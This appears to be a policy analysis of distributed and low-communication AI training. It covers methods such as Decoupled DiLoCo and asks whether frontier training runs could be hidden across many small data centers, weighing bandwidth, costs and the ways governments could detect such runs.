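Google used an interval of 24 steps for Decoupled DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps, and Douillard and colleagues went up to 2,000 with their 150-million-parameter model. A 5 Gbps link would be enough with an interval of 48,000 steps, but that is far longer than any of these, and the copies would exchange results about 37 times in a 100-day run.

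At Google's interval of 24 steps, each learner would need about 10 Tbps. That is 600 times less than the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's synchronous plan, but 2,000 times more than the fastest links in the four-region test. One fiber pair could carry it on 13 wavelengths of 800 Gbps, whereas Epoch AI's plan needed about 120 pairs. A company using Decoupled DiLoCo might therefore lease capacity in an existing cable instead of laying its own, but it couldn't rely on an ordinary internet connection.

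Smaller clusters need less bandwidth because their steps take longer. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, took 20 seconds per step. To keep the chips computing half the time, data parallelism needed a 324 Gbps link, while DiLoCo with exchanges every 300 steps needed only 1.7 Gbps. With ten times as many chips and the same batch size, each step would take about 2 seconds and DiLoCo would need roughly ten times the bandwidth.

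### Has anyone trained a frontier model this way?

No developer appears to have disclosed training a frontier model with these newer methods. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, and it didn't name any Gemini model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo when it announced the method. Douillard describes tight synchronization as highly effective for today's best models and Decoupled DiLoCo as preparation for larger ones. The method was tested on modified Gemma 4 models, but those tests don't show that Google used it for the versions it released.

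Disclosed low-communication training runs have been much smaller than frontier runs. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025), the largest of these runs trained models with about 10 to 30 billion parameters until a June 2025 test with more than 100 billion. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

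Companies could be using such methods without announcing it. Patel and colleagues expected the industry to move back toward asynchronous training as clusters grew. They also thought Google might struggle to follow, because it had designed MegaScaler, its software for dividing runs among campuses, for synchronous training. Google has since built Decoupled DiLoCo on its Pathways software, so it now has at least a research version of asynchronous training.

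Google may first use the method to add spare chips to a run that already has a fast network. In one experiment, the researchers started with four learners and added more at intervals, as if chips elsewhere became free at night. Temporarily quadrupling the number of learners cut training time by 38 percent with Decoupled DiLoCo and by 20 percent with data parallelism. Adding only a quarter more learners cut training time by 10 percent with Decoupled DiLoCo but made data parallelism 7 percent slower, partly because the other chips had to wait while each new group received a full copy of the model.

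## How does this differ from many small hidden sites?

The sites that analysts associate with known split runs are few, very large and owned or rented by well-known companies. A developer trying to hide a run at the largest scale would need hundreds or thousands of small sites. In synchronous training, each of them would need a link as fast as a large site's. The run would also use as many chips and as much electricity in total as one that wasn't hidden. Hidden sites would therefore pose a different problem for governments that want to monitor or limit frontier training than Google's and OpenAI's runs do.

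A small hidden site is a facility that its owner keeps off registers and that is too small to be noticed from its power use or appearance. Ten megawatts is a useful size for the comparison. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that outsiders can find most facilities down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and that smaller ones are much harder to find.

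| Feature | Sites behind the known split runs, or likely candidates | Many small hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Probably a handful | Hundreds or thousands for the largest runs |
| Power per site | Roughly 140 to 820 megawatts for computing equipment | About 10 megawatts or less |
| Link capacity | Fast networks that the companies control | The same capacity at every site, if training is synchronous |
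| Staff | Up to a few thousand construction workers per campus | Fewer per site, at far more addresses |
| Permits | Detailed public files for many campuses | Less in each file, but many more sites |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling units and substations are easy to see | Mostly recognizable at 10 megawatts, much less so below |
| Power use | Very large grid connections | An ordinary industrial load at each site, with the same total |
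| Chip purchases | Mostly traceable to a few owners | The same number of chips, from the same few manufacturers |

### The link doesn't shrink with the site

A gradient is the same size no matter how many chips compute it, so a site that does a thousandth of the computing sends and receives as much data at each step as a site that does half of it.

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, with 23 sites on a ring and 6 Pbps links between neighbors, can be divided further to show the effect. Suppose a company spread the same run over 1,000 sites of 10 megawatts each. Epoch AI allows about 196 kilowatts per server rack, including cooling and other overhead, and each rack has 28.8 Tbps of network ports. So:

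racks per site = 10,000 kilowatts / 196 kilowatts ≈ 51

port capacity per site = 51 × 28.8 Tbps ≈ 1.5 Pbps

capacity needed for two links = 2 × 6 Pbps = 12 Pbps

Each site would have about an eighth of the port capacity it needed, even if it used none of its ports for traffic between its own racks.

| | 23 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average power per site | 435 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
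| Port capacity per site | 64 Pbps | 1.5 Pbps |
| Capacity needed for two links | 12 Pbps | 12 Pbps |
| Cost of switches for all sites | $0.12 billion | about $5 billion |
| Delay in switches per exchange | 0.6 milliseconds | 28 milliseconds |

A different network layout would help only a little. A site at the end of a single link still has to send one gradient and receive one total, which takes 6 Pbps, or four times what its ports can carry. Epoch AI points out that separate devices could add up the gradients in place of the GPU servers, which would halve the load on the servers' ports, also to 6 Pbps.

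The shortage would slow the run but not make it impossible. With all 1.5 Pbps used for the two links, each exchange would take about 1.6 seconds, compared with a step of 4.8 seconds. If the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take about 134 days. Overlapping the exchange with computation would recover some of that time, but traffic between racks would slow the run further.

The switches' delay is a smaller problem. It adds 28 milliseconds to the 24 milliseconds light needs to go around the ring, for a total of 52 milliseconds. If the sites somehow had their 6 Pbps links, the whole exchange would take about 0.24 seconds, close to Epoch AI's allowance of 5 percent of a step.

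Switches would cost about $5 billion because each site needs about 240 of them, however few racks it has. That is about 2 percent of the $240 billion that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the data centers and racks together. Transceivers would cost more. Each 6 Pbps link needs 15,000 of them at 800 Gbps, so 1,000 links would need 15 million. Sites along the same 4,800 km ring would be about 5 km apart and could use cheap short-range models, but even at an illustrative $1,000 each, the transceivers would cost $15 billion.

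Epoch AI did not analyze training across many small hidden sites in detail, but it wrote in a footnote that a run across more than 1,000 sites would need different strategies to deal with bandwidth, delays, switch costs and hardware limits.

Link bandwidth is much less of an obstacle for smaller models, because the bandwidth required falls in proportion to the number of parameters. With the same step time, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need links of about 170 Tbps, and two such links would use less than a quarter of a 10-megawatt site's ports. The site would have enough ports for models of up to around 9 trillion parameters.

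Whether small sites can work also depends on the kind of model. A conventional model that needed the same computing as Epoch AI's mixture-of-experts model would need links only an eighteenth as fast, which the 10-megawatt sites could handle. The port calculation therefore rules out small sites only for one demanding design.

Even 170 Tbps is a very fast link for a building with 51 racks, about 17,000 times as fast as a 10 Gbps business internet connection. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo need much less bandwidth, with some loss of quality.

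### What each site gives away

Dividing a run reduces how much of its power demand any one utility or satellite analyst sees, but it doesn't reduce the total. A 10-gigawatt run would still need nearly as much power as New York City's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at 11 gigawatts.

A 10-megawatt site uses about as much power as 8,000 American homes. Its utility would know about the load, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that some ordinary industrial customers draw as much around the clock, so the size of the load doesn't identify an AI data center. Still, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that governments could share electricity data more easily than other intelligence, and that inspectors could visit any site with unusually high consumption. That would work well for a campus of several hundred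 megawatts, where even the power lines are visible from space. At 10 megawatts, inspectors would have many more places to visit.

A thousand such sites would still be a conspicuous addition to the world's data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. By that estimate, 1,000 new sites would increase the total by at least 75 percent, though the estimate is probably too low because it misses some private and Chinese facilities.

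Satellite images help most while a site is under construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this use as highly feasible within a year, but warns that images probably can't tell AI data centers from other data centers and may not always tell them from other industrial buildings. Infrared images can add evidence that a data center is running, because constant cooling keeps its temperature steady through the day.

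Outside analysts have become much better at finding large sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 sites that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent. Analysts have also estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

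However, the next 13 sites raised estimated coverage only from 44 to 46 percent, partly because the total stock of chips kept growing. Both figures also have wide margins of error. Still, this is what one would expect if the largest sites are the easiest to find and each further percentage point takes more searching.

The groups that track data centers with satellite images also concentrate on large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* names two of them, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies for purposes such as business forecasting, so it has little reason to look for an unannounced 10-megawatt building.

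The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten based it on one piece of open research, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also assumed that nobody was trying to hide the facility. If somebody were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they thought sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

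Staff are another source of information about a site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. A 10-megawatt site needs far fewer people and attracts less local attention. But a training run split across many such sites needs at least as many people in total, and could easily need more, because each site must have its own technicians, security and deliveries.

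Repairs would be harder across 1,000 small sites than on one large campus. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a 10-megawatt site with about 3,700 GPUs would have nearly two hardware failures a day. All 1,000 sites would have about 1,800 a day, the same as a single 10-gigawatt campus, but spare parts and technicians would have to reach 1,000 locations.

Any of those people could report what they know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programs and records of each chip's successive owners could work even if a developer split its work over relatively small clusters. Both methods depend less on the size of a building than satellite images do.

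Having more sites also gives investigators more chances. If each of 1,000 sites had a 1 percent chance of discovery during the run, and the chances were independent, then:

chance that nobody discovers any site = 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

With a 0.1 percent chance per site, the result would be about 37 percent. Both probabilities are invented, and real discoveries would not be independent, so the calculation shows only how quickly the risks add up. It also assumes that discovering one site exposes the others. That is reasonable if investigators can trace the site's network traffic, chip purchases or staff to the other sites, but they might mistake it for an isolated small data center.

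### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would use about 3.7 million GPUs, whether they were at one site or a thousand. The supply of such chips depends on very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

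Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data to estimate how many chips unknown owners could hold. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. About 1.1 million more belonged to owners in China, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could also trace many of those 3.4 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

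A million chips would be far too few for the 10-gigawatt run, even if one organization had them all. But a million is about ten times the 100,000 GPUs that outside observers guess OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. As with the link calculation, the evidence that a hidden run is implausible is strongest for the largest runs.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. It records who owns a chip but not who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so a list of chip owners would miss two of the leading developers. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is.

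Still, inspectors could use records of chip sales to find much of what satellites can't detect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an international agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly argues that even a classified government program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some stage.

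### The dispute over detection

Researchers disagree about whether split training will make frontier runs hard to find, partly because they have different kinds of run in mind. Epoch AI considers companies that want to train a model efficiently, and concludes in a footnote that very small data centers would offer them little advantage, "except perhaps for concealing them". On this view, the lack of frontier runs across small sites is little evidence that they wouldn't work, because no ordinary company has a reason to try one.

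In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Heim and Pilz argue that the worry about AI policy is overstated. Only around a dozen companies, they say, own data centers that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already collect data on how much their customers use, and they could share it to catch a customer who split a training run among several providers.

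According to the article, the data centers in a split training run would still be too big to hide. If they were small enough to hide, connecting them would take huge amounts of fiber and construction work that is easy to track.

The argument about chip owners holds up well for the largest runs, but the one about fiber assumes frequent exchanges of large gradients. A smaller model needs much less network capacity, and companies can sometimes lease existing cable, which leaves a contract with a carrier but no trench. Google's test with a 12-billion-parameter model used only existing internet connections between data centers. According to the article, a shift to reinforcement learning could also reduce the need for large facilities or big fiber projects.

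In one small example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines over the internet to generate attempts at tasks and improve a model with 32 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. The project started from a model that someone else had pre-trained, and it operated in public.

Kryś and colleagues expect distributed and decentralized training to make detection harder and to increase the risk that developers will split runs to stay below legal thresholds. Cloud providers would have to share information to detect such splitting, and the researchers think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. They are unsure how likely anyone is to split runs this way.

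They still think computing power matters, however. Low-communication training changes how a developer can arrange its chips but doesn't reduce the number it needs, so they expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain useful. This is close to Heim and Pilz's position, and the two sides differ mainly on how much governments can still learn by looking for buildings.

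*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a researcher named Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it would require control of all distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument is strongest for general-purpose computers and consumer graphics cards, and weaker for frontier training, which depends on specialized chips from a few manufacturers.

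In a December 2025 study, Epoch AI judged training over the internet technically feasible at frontier scale, but doubted that the groups attempting it would gather enough computing power this decade. Their runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. At those rates, closing the thousandfold gap would take about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's calculation, so the groups would catch up around 2031 only if their faster growth continued.

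Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will reach frontier scale, based on comparisons with past projects. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days. That is similar to GPT-4 and well behind current models. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would buy roughly a gigawatt-scale AI site. Such a site could do about 3 × 10^27 calculations, enough for a frontier run when Epoch AI wrote. The Bitcoin comparison therefore suggests more room for growth than Epoch AI's conclusion does, although Bitcoin miners earn money directly from their machines and people who lend chips for AI training may not.

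This forecast concerns open networks that recruit contributors in public. A government or wealthy company trying to train in secret could pay for chips but would have to avoid attention while buying them. Epoch AI nevertheless argues that if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centers, rules cannot cover models small enough to be trained over the internet.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman's 2026 simulation study, finds that developers could feasibly evade such rules, although efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international agreement to restrict AI development, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a combination of detection methods, including random inspections by the United States and China, would make it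 "highly unlikely" that an illicit training operation stayed secret.

These findings are compatible, because a run can be technically possible but hard to hide. But MIRI's conclusion assumes that the two countries have agreed to inspections, and MIRI has an interest in showing that its proposed agreement is enforceable. Without such an agreement, investigators would have fewer powers, though a developer would also have less reason to hide its training.

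The difficulty of hiding a run also depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would use 5 × 10^28, between 50 and 50,000 times as much. The difficulty of spreading that run over 1,000 small sites is therefore weak evidence that the smallest prohibited runs would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect regulators to have to lower the limits over time as training methods improve, and they think the search for hidden sites is likely to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

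### From the known runs to a hidden one

Google and OpenAI have trained frontier models at several sites, and some people conclude from this that someone else could secretly train one at many small sites. That conclusion depends on several claims, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

The best-supported claim is that a frontier training run split across data centers can still produce a good model, as Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 show.

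It is less certain that the sites can be far apart for frontier runs, because neither Google nor OpenAI gave distances. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia is better evidence, but it used only 3,072 GPUs.

The known frontier runs don't support the idea that ordinary internet links are enough. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo over slow links does, but only for a model with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's parameters.

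Evidence about training across large numbers of sites is also missing. Even Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used at most 16 groups of chips, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of sites in question.

Gemini 2.5 also does not show that small sites work, even if each building contributed only 10 to 20 megawatts to the run. Chips on a large campus can share its substation, repair staff and connection to Google's network with many other buildings. An isolated site would have to provide all of these itself.

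Google and OpenAI also didn't have to acquire chips in secret, so their success doesn't show whether an unknown buyer could collect enough chips for a frontier run without a manufacturer, cloud provider or government noticing.

Google and OpenAI had little reason to hide that their data centers existed, yet outsiders still can't say with confidence where either company trained these models. This is limited evidence that a company could keep the details of a run private at publicly known sites, but not that it could hide the sites themselves. In that case, a regulator would need the company's records or access to the machines to learn more.
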